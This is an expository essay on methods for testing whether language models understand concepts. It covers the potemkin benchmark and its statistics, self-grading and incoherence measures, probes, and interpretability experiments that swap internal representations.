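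The difficulty also arises with text that isn't misleading. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a short program with an explicit loop in two of five attempts. When the prompt also told it to use helper variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", it used a loop in all five. Asked beforehand, the model correctly noted that variable names don't require a loop, but it wrongly predicted that the instruction would therefore make no difference.

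Models can learn to predict themselves better. Zeng and colleagues trained three families of open models on questions about their own behaviour, and the models' scores improved, to some extent even on kinds of question left out of the training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also reports large gains from training models on the measured effects of edits to their prompts. Neither result shows that the models observe their own workings, since they could have improved by learning general facts about how language models behave. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. In that experiment, models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict them.

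### What a failed edit says about the concept

If an edit fails only because the model's later answer differs from the one the edit was meant to produce, the model may still understand the concept. No concept determines the size at which o3 would call a house expensive, so its failures on that task aren't evidence of poor understanding. The same is true of questions about loans and incomes. The editing task in the potemkin benchmark, which tests whether models can use concepts they can define, is better suited to testing understanding because its edits are graded against the truth.

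An edit that is wrong when judged against the correct answer is better evidence, but the model may fail because working backwards is harder than working forwards. To find the box's final weight in the original question, a model multiplies and adds. To make the box weigh 25 pounds, it has to solve an equation or think of adding a step. The tester can check for this difficulty by asking what starting weight would give 25 pounds. If the model answers 3.5, it can do the mathematics and probably has trouble turning the solution into an edit. The tester should also let the model write out its working.

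A mismatch between a correct edit and a later answer can be a random slip, which repeated runs would reveal. A different prompt may also produce better edits. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy used several wordings for this reason, but they caution that failure with all of them doesn't prove a model can't do the task.

Success also needs a control, because with only two possible answers, a clumsy edit that leaves the model guessing will produce the target answer half the time. The tester can also ask for an edit that keeps the answer the same. A model that has learned to replace "force" with "acceleration" whenever someone asks for an edit will fail this second test.

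Wrong edits, like wrong answers, are most informative when they follow the same rule in different settings. Suppose a model makes the truck heavier to make the forces unequal, then makes one of two canoes and one of two skaters heavier for the same reason. If it also keeps predicting unequal forces when it answers its edited questions, its errors are unlikely to come from a slip or a badly worded prompt, even though it answered the original truck question correctly.

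## Comparing a model's definition of a concept with its use of it

In the last of the seven tests, a language model defines a concept and then attempts tasks that require using it. Many textbooks in the model's training data state Newton's third law, so repeating the law is little evidence that the model can apply it to a crash.

The best-known version of this comparison is in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses the term "potemkin", after the sham villages, for cases where a model defines a concept correctly but then misuses it. In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it has to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ends in "out", it chooses "soft". When asked, it seems to recognise that the two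 words don't rhyme.

### Why an exam that works for people may fail for models

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

To make this precise, they take the set X of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a person might hold, so each member other than f\* is a human misunderstanding. A keystone is a set S of strings, with none to spare, for which

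if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, nobody who misunderstands the concept can get the whole keystone right.

The table covers three situations, each with the true statement that the two bodies exert equal forces on each other. Suppose that people misunderstand Newton's third law in only two ways, by thinking that the heavier body pushes harder or that the faster one does. A 1 in the table means that someone with that interpretation accepts the statement.

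| Interpretation | A moving car hits a parked car of the same mass | A truck and a lighter car collide at the same speed | Two skaters of equal mass push apart from a standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The heavier body pushes harder | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The faster body pushes harder | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The law applies only to vehicles | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two statements about vehicles form a keystone, because a person who accepts both can't hold either misunderstanding. An examiner has no reason to ask about the skaters, since every person gets them right. But a model might have the interpretation in the bottom row, which no person holds. That model would pass the exam and then fail on the skaters.

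Mancoridis and colleagues write F_l for the set of interpretations that models can hold, and conclude that a keystone is a valid test of models if F_l = F_h. This condition is stronger than necessary, since it is enough that models have no misunderstandings that people lack. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f\* on the whole keystone but disagrees on some other string. Each such string is a potemkin.

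The argument is valid, but it doesn't allow for slips. A physicist who misreads one question in a thousand no longer matches f\*. If F_h includes such patterns of answers, no short exam can be a keystone, even for people. If F_h leaves them out, the theory excludes people's slips while the experiment counts those of models.

The definition also makes understanding all or nothing. *Understanding Large Language Models* objects to this way of thinking in general. It cites researchers who saw reasoning models fail on larger versions of logic puzzles and concluded that the models don't think. It replies that this conclusion follows only if an ability is either fully present or absent.

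### Thirty-two concepts, seven models

The benchmark covers 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the analogy, 9 concepts from game theory, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The keystone for each concept is its definition. Mancoridis and colleagues marked the definitions themselves and judged 94.2% of them correct. Three tasks then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined:

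- **Classifying.** The model says whether an example is a true instance of the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues wrote some of the literary examples and took others from recent poetry competitions, while doctoral students in economics wrote those for game theory. The examples of biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- **Generating.** The model writes an example that also meets other requirements, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
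- **Editing.** The model changes an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance of the concept. The task resembles the self-generated counterfactuals described earlier.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. On classification questions, Mancoridis and colleagues double that share so that a model guessing between yes and no scores 1.

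| Model | Classifying: wrong answers | Classifying: potemkin rate | Generating: potemkin rate | Editing: potemkin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
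| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 27.5% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The overall rate of 0.55 for classifying is 1 minus the chance-corrected score, so it means that the models gave the wrong answer about 27.5% of the time. The 0.40 for generating and editing can be read directly as 40% of responses being wrong. In the conference version, Mancoridis and colleagues print 0.44 as the overall rate for classifying. This is probably a mistake, because the seven rows above it are unchanged and still average 0.55.

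*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that doubling inflates the numbers. Doubling is a standard correction, though the doubled figure is easy to misread. The post then halves all three columns, including the two that Mancoridis and colleagues never doubled, so it reports 20% for generating and editing instead of the correct 40%.

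The three kinds of concept don't count equally in these averages. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 edited examples, because a program could mark them. If each kind counted equally, the overall rate for editing would be about 0.35 instead of 0.40.

### Whether people who can define a concept can use it

The premise that people who can define a concept can also use it has some merit. Queloz and Beckmann point out that asking someone to explain a principle is a quick way to judge their competence without a long record of their performance. They also list two other quick checks, asking about a counterfactual and setting an especially hard case, but the benchmark's keystone uses only the explanation.

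Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people. They answered the objection that people might fail them too with examples of errors that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. Because they chose those examples to illustrate the point, the examples don't show how many of the other errors a person might have made.

The premise looks doubtful for Newton's third law. After their mechanics course, 39% of the Pittsburgh students still thought the truck pushes harder than the car, and many of them could presumably recite the law. The LessWrong post makes the same objection, that students memorise definitions to pass exams, and adds that some people can give examples of a concept they can't define. Its author still doubts that people would do as badly as the models did. That guess is reasonable for haikus but less obviously so for constructing a game with a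 given equilibrium.

Students of literature, economics or psychology who defined the concept correctly could serve as a comparison group. If they got 20% of the classifications wrong, compared with the models' 27.5%, most of the apparent potemkins would be ordinary errors on hard or debatable questions.

Even a large difference between people and models would show only that a definition is a poor keystone for models. Mancoridis and colleagues go further and conclude that high potemkin rates invalidate existing benchmarks as measures of understanding. But most exams require students to use concepts, and few can be passed with definitions alone. The conference version of their paper describes convincing evidence of understanding as a person defining a haiku and also providing a few examples.

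To address this, Mancoridis and colleagues simulated longer keystones, made of the definition and several correct classifications. They found that models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions. If all ten have to be right, a model with 90% accuracy would succeed on about 35% of concepts (0.9¹⁰), so this measure can hide much improvement.

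As of October 2026, Mancoridis and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these criticisms, and nobody appears to have published a replication of the benchmark or results for newer models. All seven models are long out of date.

### Disputed labels, extra requirements and slips

Some of the models' errors may be disagreements with debatable labels. Three psychologists voted on whether the writer of each Reddit post showed a given bias, and two votes were enough to set the correct answer. Models got about 35% of these classifications wrong, compared with 21% in game theory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 31% wrong. But when it wrote examples of the same biases, or added a line to a post to introduce or remove one, psychologists accepted every response that counted. A model that didn't understand the biases could hardly have done that, so many of its classification errors probably come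 from ambiguous posts.

Grading the editing task for biases is also a matter of opinion. In one post, a woman complains at length about her boyfriend, and the model must add one line of dialogue that makes it obvious she isn't assuming his motives are selfish. The model's line is that he may just be having a bad day. Two careful readers could disagree about whether this line outweighs the rest of the post.

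In game theory, extra requirements caused a different problem. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. To show that it could use this concept, a model had to build a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, and sometimes every number in the table had to be different. One misplaced number makes the answer wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generating task in game theory, although it classified 82% of the game-theory examples correctly. It may have recognised the concepts but been unable to construct a table that met all the conditions.

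*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a similar failure in a newer model. Claude 4.7 Opus had to write sentences whose word counts formed a palindrome, with the last sentence as long as the first, the second-to-last as long as the second, and so on. Its written reasoning showed that it had grasped the pattern, but it miscounted by one word in two of the three pairs. Llama 405B gave less evidence of grasping the pattern but got a perfect score, because it wrote no explicit reasoning and ended by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order.

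Researchers disagree about what to call such failures. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that models can flawlessly explain procedures, such as comparing decimals, that they can't reliably carry out, and it credits them with comprehension because they can explain them. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude from the same kind of gap that the model doesn't understand. The working definition used here requires success across varied cases, so a model that can only explain a procedure doesn't meet it, though one that occasionally miscounts still might.

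The generating task can't separate slips from misunderstandings, because it used only one response for each model and concept. A model that writes nine correct haikus out of ten and one that always writes lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables could both fail on a single attempt. Each model's rate is also based on at most 32 responses, which gives it a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### Having a model judge its own examples

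A model might fail because it has a consistent but wrong idea of the concept, or because its answers conflict with one another. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each example to the model that had written it and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. The incoherence score is the share of examples for which the model's answer contradicted its original label, again doubled.

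GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it gave conflicting answers on about 102 of its 320 examples (32%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03, or about five of 320 examples, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. The overall score was 0.22.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins come from incoherence as well as from wrong ideas. Judging by their figures, incoherence seems to explain little of the difference between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were by far the most incoherent of the seven models in the main benchmark, but they made fewer classification errors than all the others except DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2-VL had an incoherence score of only 0.13 but the highest potemkin rates for classifying and generating.

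A model can also score low while misunderstanding the concept. If it consistently treated haikus as poems with a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, it would write them that way, classify them as haikus and score 0. The model also writes its own examples, so it can stay coherent by writing obvious ones, which are easier to judge than examples an economist has designed to be tricky.

High scores have more than one explanation too. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, so it disagreed with itself slightly more often than it would by chance. But the model had to write equal numbers of true and false examples, so a judge that always answered "no" would produce a score of 1 even if every example was what the prompt requested. Signal detection theory, used earlier to separate reluctance to choose "none" from ignorance, could separate this habit from real confusion. That would require knowing how often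 the model rejects its true examples and how often it accepts its false ones, but the published scores combine the two rates. It is also unclear whether incoherent answers mean that the model's internal representations are incoherent.

### The automated procedure

The last measurement by Mancoridis and colleagues needs no human grading. It starts with questions from MMLU. When a model answers one correctly, it writes five new questions about the same concept and answers them. It also writes a second version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades the answers, and a potemkin is counted whenever the model rejects an answer that was supposed to be right or accepts one that was supposed to be wrong. Overall, this happened 31% of the time, which gives a rate of 0.62 after doubling.

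In one example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then made up a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that the two people were third cousins, which is right because each is a great-grandchild of one of the brothers. But when grading that answer, Claude marked it wrong. Claude may have had a confused idea of cousins or may have miscounted the generations once.

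Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound. They argue that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and either mistake reveals a misunderstanding. If it accepts a wrong answer, the procedure misses the error, so the true rate can only be higher. This argument holds for errors in general if each question has one clear answer, but the errors need not all be conceptual. The grader is instructed to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, is completely correct, so a model may reject a right answer because its explanation is incomplete. The model may also fail to introduce a real error when it alters an answer, leaving the altered answer acceptable.

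Random mistakes can also raise the score. Suppose a model understands every concept but makes random mistakes in 10% of its answers and 10% of its grades. It will reject its own answer whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If it were equally reliable at making and grading altered answers, the doubled rate would be 0.36, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, which was the lowest of the nine.

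The doubled figure isn't a lower bound on the share of wrong answers either. If a model answered every question correctly but graded by flipping a coin, half of its grades would be wrong, so its potemkin rate would be 1.

The reasoning models did well on incoherence but not on this measure.

| Model | Incoherence | Automated potemkin rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
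| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |

The LessWrong post raises this contrast as an open question. One possible explanation is that the automated procedure mostly measures how strictly a model grades. If half of the graded answers contain a planted error, a lenient grader that accepts all the good answers and 66% of the faulty ones will be wrong 33% of the time and score 0.66. A grader that accepts nearly everything would score near 0.86. The models would then differ more in how readily they accept a plausible answer than in how well they understand the concepts. The published rates can't confirm this, because they don't separate good answers that the model rejected from faulty ones it accepted.

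### Judging answers and listing them

Much of the doubt about these results comes from questions with debatable answers and from models marking their own work. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (August 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues reported a test that avoids both problems. They showed models 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". The model judged each word separately in one version of the test and listed all the words that fit the rule in the other. A program marked the answers in both versions.

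They scored each version by

F1 = 2 × (correct words chosen) / (words chosen + words that fit the rule)

which is 1 for a perfect selection. If five of the 15 words fit and the model chooses four words, three of them correctly, the score is 6/9, or 0.67.

With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 when it judged the words and 0.67 when it listed them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.96 and 0.88. Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with computer programs. The models either judged whether a finished program was correct or wrote tests that should accept correct programs and reject faulty ones. The table shows how much better the models were at judging.

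| Task | GPT-5.1, reasoning off | GPT-5.1, reasoning on | Opus 4.8, reasoning off | Opus 4.8, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing words that fit a rule | 0.259 | 0.008 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| Writing tests for programs | 0.309 | 0.441 | 0.274 | 0.096 |

Reasoning almost removed the gap for words, probably because the model could check them one at a time before writing the list. It also clearly improved the program tests written by Opus 4.8, which accepted 79% of correct programs with reasoning and 49% without. GPT-5.1's tests accepted 32% with reasoning and 39% without, a difference within the margin of error.

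GPT-5.1 surely knows what a double letter is. Chen and colleagues confirmed this kind of knowledge in smaller models by asking them to write the rule as a short program. Qwen2.5-14B's program scored 0.999 at choosing words, while the model itself scored 0.76 when it judged the words and 0.48 when it listed them. The prompt had already stated the rule, so writing the program was mostly translation. Even so, a model that can express a rule exactly but applies it badly fits the description of a potemkin. The cause here seems to be the difficulty of producing a complete list in one pass. Part of that difficulty comes from the answer format, since Qwen2.5-14B's score rose by 0.13 when it had to mark every word as fitting or not instead of listing those that fit.

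Some of the failures in the potemkin benchmark may have similar causes, since six of its seven models answered without a reasoning mode. The seventh, DeepSeek-R1, made the fewest classification errors but tied for the most editing errors, so reasoning wouldn't have prevented all the failures.

Chen and colleagues also found that when Qwen2.5-14B wrote tests for programs, it chose good inputs but miscalculated the outputs. Each test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should return. Only 21% of the model's sets of tests accepted a program known to be correct. The researchers then kept the model's inputs and replaced its wrong outputs with those that the correct program returned. The share of usable sets rose to 69%, and these still rejected about 95% of faulty programs.

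A tester can separate the steps of the truck question in the same way. If a model states the third law correctly but then answers that the truck exerts the larger force, the tester can put the model's statement of the law into a new conversation and ask the question again. A correct answer would suggest that the model can apply the law but didn't do so the first time. If the model still answers "the truck", the tester can ask it to name the two forces that the law says are equal. A model that names the truck's push on the car and the car's push on the truck, but still calls one of them larger, is contradicting its own statement of the law.

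## What the answers show about concepts inside the model

When GPT-4o wrote examples of concepts and later judged them, it contradicted itself about a third of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude from such results that models contain "conflicting representations of the same idea". A representation is a pattern in the numbers that a model computes between reading a question and answering it. They compared only what the models wrote and didn't examine those numbers.

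Contradictory answers can come from two conflicting representations of a concept, or from a single representation that the model applies well when it writes an example and badly when it judges one. Similarly, a physicist who misreads an exam question about the third law can answer wrongly without having a second idea of the law.

### Three ways to store a concept

A model might use one representation of Newton's third law whenever the law matters, whether it is defining the law, answering a multiple-choice question or explaining a crash. It might instead have a separate routine for each task, learned from a different kind of text. Or it might store only associations, such as a link between colliding vehicles and the words "both the same".

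| Test result | One shared representation | Separate routines | Stored associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every variant right, in new settings too | Expected | Possible if every routine is good | Unlikely |
| Definition right, use wrong | Possible if the model fails to apply what it has | Expected | Expected |
| Answer changes when only the wording does | Possible if the new wording activates the representation weakly | Possible if the new wording triggers another routine | Expected |
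| Old answer kept after an answer-changing edit | Possible if the model overlooks the edit | Possible | Expected |
| Same mistake in every format | Expected if the representation is wrong | Unlikely | Unlikely unless the mistake is common online |

Most of these results fit more than one arrangement inside the model. Success in new settings is good evidence against stored associations, but it does little to show whether the model has one representation or several good routines. The gap between definition and use that Mancoridis and colleagues measured is compatible with all three.

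A tester can learn a little more by checking whether a model fails on the same concepts when defining them and when using them. Suppose it defines 90 of 100 concepts correctly and uses 70 correctly. If separate routines handled the two tasks and failed independently, the model would do both for about 63 concepts (0.9 × 0.7 × 100). If it had no representation of the 10 concepts it can't define, it would fail to use those 10 as well, and would do both for 70. But a count of 70 wouldn't prove that the model has one representation, because rare concepts are harder in every format, which would make separate routines tend to fail together too.

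### Block's table, and competence without performance

Ned Block gave the classic argument that behaviour can't settle whether a system understands. He imagined a look-up table that holds a conversation without understanding it, using replies that programmers wrote. He argued that the only intelligence in the exchange is the programmers', and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it.

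The table could never be built. Even if each of the 20 words in a question had only 10 sensible choices, there would be 10²⁰ questions, a hundred million times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model. Block answered that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because he was using it to attack a definition of intelligence.

It helps a tester to estimate how much of the test a model could have stored. With 100 pairs of objects, 20 possible masses for each object and 10 wordings, the truck question has 400,000 versions. A model is unlikely to have stored them all, but it doesn't need to, because it can answer every version with the shortcut "force means the same".

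A model's failure is as hard to interpret as its success. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it. Someone who knows English grammar can still lose track of a long sentence. (Koralus and Brandom instead use "competence" for the reliable behaviour itself.) In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ask whether language models have a similar gap between what they know and what they do.

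The objection to this distinction is that it can be used to excuse any failure. To prevent that, the tester should say in advance what is limiting the model, then remove that limit and check whether the model does better. Turning on GPT-5.1's reasoning mode almost closed the gap between judging words and listing them, so it is fair to call its poor lists a failure of performance. Reasoning didn't improve its tests for computer programs, so there is no support for excusing those failures in the same way.

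A model can also perform well without having learned the rule that seems to explain its performance. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits. The models, which weren't language models, predicted the planets' paths accurately, but the researchers examined their internals and found that the models had consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics.

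### Linear probes and interventions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, separates behavioural study, which treats a model as a black box, from mechanistic study, which examines the computations that produce its output. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, here called the state, which every layer updates. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final state. Attention heads, which are components of the layers, move information from one token to another.

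A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off the state. To find out whether a model represents truth, a researcher records its states for many true and false statements and finds weights for the formula

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the state, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. The weights should give true statements positive scores and false ones negative scores. The researcher then applies the same weights to new statements.

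The new statements are essential because a probe given 4,096 numbers per state can almost always separate 200 statements perfectly, even if the researcher labels them true or false by tossing a coin. Hewitt and Liang proposed a further safeguard in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. If a probe predicts random labels nearly as well as real ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its ability to memorise.

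Probes can also pick up a property that accompanies the one of interest. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on 16 models and found that probes trained to separate true from false relied partly on spurious correlations. Similarly, a probe for Newton's third law might detect only that the text mentions a force.

Even a probe that reads the right property doesn't show that the model uses it. To show that, the researcher needs to intervene by changing the model's internal state and letting it finish its answer. If the answer changes as predicted, and a random change of the same size doesn't have this effect, the altered pattern can control the answer.

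### How a model chooses the letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to choose an answer and find the letter beside it. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues studied the second step in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They traced it to a small set of components, including attention heads that pick out the correct letter. These heads seemed to track an option's position in the list, but position only partly explained their behaviour when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random ones.

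Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, traced the choice of letter in later open models to attention in a few middle layers. A small number of heads then raised that letter's probability. Both studies used models that are now outdated, but they show that converting an answer into a letter is a separate task.

A model could therefore represent equal forces and still choose B. A tester can check for this without examining the model's internals by adding "The two forces are equal" to the truck question. If the model still chooses the wrong letter, the error comes from the format rather than its grasp of the third law.

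### Whether different wordings lead to the same representation

If a model has one representation of a concept, different wordings should lead to it. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) tested something close to this on four open models with up to 9 billion parameters. He used 2,256 facts about subjects such as people, towns and films, chosen so that the same answers recurred. For each answer, he averaged the model's states over all the questions that had received it. The average for Argentina, for example, covers questions about people's citizenship, the locations of towns and the origins of films.

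He then checked which average the model's state for each new question was closest to. Late in the network, the closest average was the one for the model's own answer in 86% to 94% of cases, compared with 6% to 8% when the answers were shuffled and 11% to 18% when he used the spelling of the question instead of the state. Averages computed from plainly worded questions worked just as well on casual rewordings. Averages computed from one type of question, such as citizenship, worked on other types in 76% to 91% of cases.

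To see whether the models used these patterns, Rana took questions that a model had answered wrongly and changed the state to

h′ = h + (c_right − c_given)

where h is the original state, c_right is the average state for the right answer, and c_given is the average for the answer the model gave. Late in the network, this change made the model give the right answer 83% to 97% of the time. Random changes of the same size did so 2% to 4% of the time.

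This is good evidence that many questions lead to a shared representation of the answer, but it doesn't show that the model represents the rule that produces the answer. Every truck question about force might lead to the same pattern for "both the same" whether the model applies Newton's third law or repeats a phrase. Rana also notes that the pattern may be a plan to say a certain word, and that changes made late in the model are so close to the output that they could insert the answer directly.

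Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, studied tasks instead of answers. A user can ask for a word's opposite with an instruction, such as "The antonym of push is", or by listing pairs of opposites. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on antonyms varied by up to a factor of four across prompts. The researchers looked for attention heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task. For antonyms, the words included "opposite" and "reverse".

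Across 17 simple tasks, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads. Prompts that led to correct answers activated the heads more strongly, and when Yang and colleagues raised the activation in failed prompts, some of them succeeded. A model can therefore fail because the wording activates a shared representation too weakly, which is an alternative explanation for many of the failures on reworded questions. However, the 73% figure covers only prompts that the model answered correctly, and it depends on a loose definition. A head qualified if a single suitable word appeared among its top ten in at least a tenth of the prompts.

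The same models also have parts that differ by format. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found that instructions and examples rely on mostly different heads for another kind of task representation. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studied how small models identify who receives something in a sentence with two names. It found several families of circuits, which are groups of components that work together, where earlier researchers had assumed one. The models used some of the same heads when the order of the names changed, but at least one of those heads carried a different signal for each order.

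Clusters in a model's states don't by themselves show that it uses separate routines. *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-32B was given the same logic problems in 15 formats. Its states formed 15 tight clusters, one for each format. This looks like stronger evidence of separation, but the clusters were already distinct at the start of the network, where a state reflects little more than the words themselves. If the format shifts a state by 10 units in one direction and the answer shifts it by 1 unit in another, the states will cluster by format, but a probe for the answer could still work equally well in all 15 formats.

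### Truth representations that weaken under rewording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that how well a model represents the truth of a statement depends on how the statement is worded. They tested ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them into French or Spanish, or reordering the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. Then they trained new probes on the altered statements, so a probe couldn't fail just because it had learned from the originals.

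A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On simple statements in their original form, Llama 3.1 8B's probes scored at least 0.96. The scores fell as the statements became less like ordinary text. On MMLU, they fell about as fast for questions the model normally answered correctly as for the whole set. Adding a "not" to a statement made little difference to one type of probe, so not every small edit lowers the scores much.

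Haller and colleagues conclude that brittle test scores probably come partly from brittle knowledge. A model may therefore answer a familiar question correctly without having a representation that survives rewording. But the evidence has gaps. The model answered the original questions correctly, but that doesn't show it could still answer the altered ones. The probes also read only the state at the last token, and the information may have been elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that typos and Yoda's word order are stranger than the rewordings a tester would use.

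These findings don't necessarily contradict Rana's, because he sorted states by the answer that the model gave, right or wrong. A model could reach the same state every time it is about to say "Argentina" and still fail to retrieve "Argentina" when the question has typos. When Rana computed the averages from the true answers instead, they identified the true answer in only 61% to 75% of cases.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

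A wrong answer doesn't prove that the information is missing. Gekhman and colleagues asked three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, record labels, authors and manufacturers. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them. Then they measured

K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

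in two ways, by the probabilities the model gives and by a linear probe of its states.

One question was who produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Two of the candidate answers were correct, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B's probabilities for the answers ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, because the model strongly favoured "BMW". Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

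On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best method based on the model's output, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Whether a model "knows" something that only a probe can find is partly a matter of definition. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, so it used labels that the model didn't have. Using the probe to choose among each model's own 1,000 answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. The study also tested only single facts, so it doesn't show whether a model can hold a rule that it fails to apply.

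*FactoryBench* (2026) found a similar gap with industrial machines. A probe could determine from a model's states whether a machine had a fault, but the model's answers to the same yes-or-no question were unreliable.

Multiple choice can bring out some of this knowledge. For questions that the models had answered wrongly without options, Rana counted how often a model then chose the right option in at least three of four orders. Guessing would do this about 5% of the time. Three of the models did it for 52% to 60% of their errors, and the smallest did it for 6%. In these cases, the right answer's average was usually among the nearest to the model's state partway through the network before the model had seen any options. A model that fails an open question but passes the multiple-choice version may therefore be using partial knowledge, and not only clues in the options.

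### Swapping one concept for another

The strongest test of a shared representation is to replace it and see whether every answer that depends on it changes. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represented Texas before answering "Austin". It answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with the one for California.

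In July 2026, Anthropic followed this with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal states that makes it more likely to say that word, now or later. They then swapped the amounts of two of these directions in a state and left the rest unchanged. For example, a state with 5 units of "France" and 1 of "China" would end up with 1 unit of "France" and 5 of "China".

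After that swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave China's capital, language and continent when asked about France's. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers differently, or the researchers may not have found the right directions for them.

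Swaps also worked on intermediate steps that the model didn't write out. When asked how many legs the web-spinning animal has, the model represented "spider" internally and answered 8. When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap succeeded 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

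These results suggest that one representation serves several tasks, but another experiment found separate routes for the same information. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

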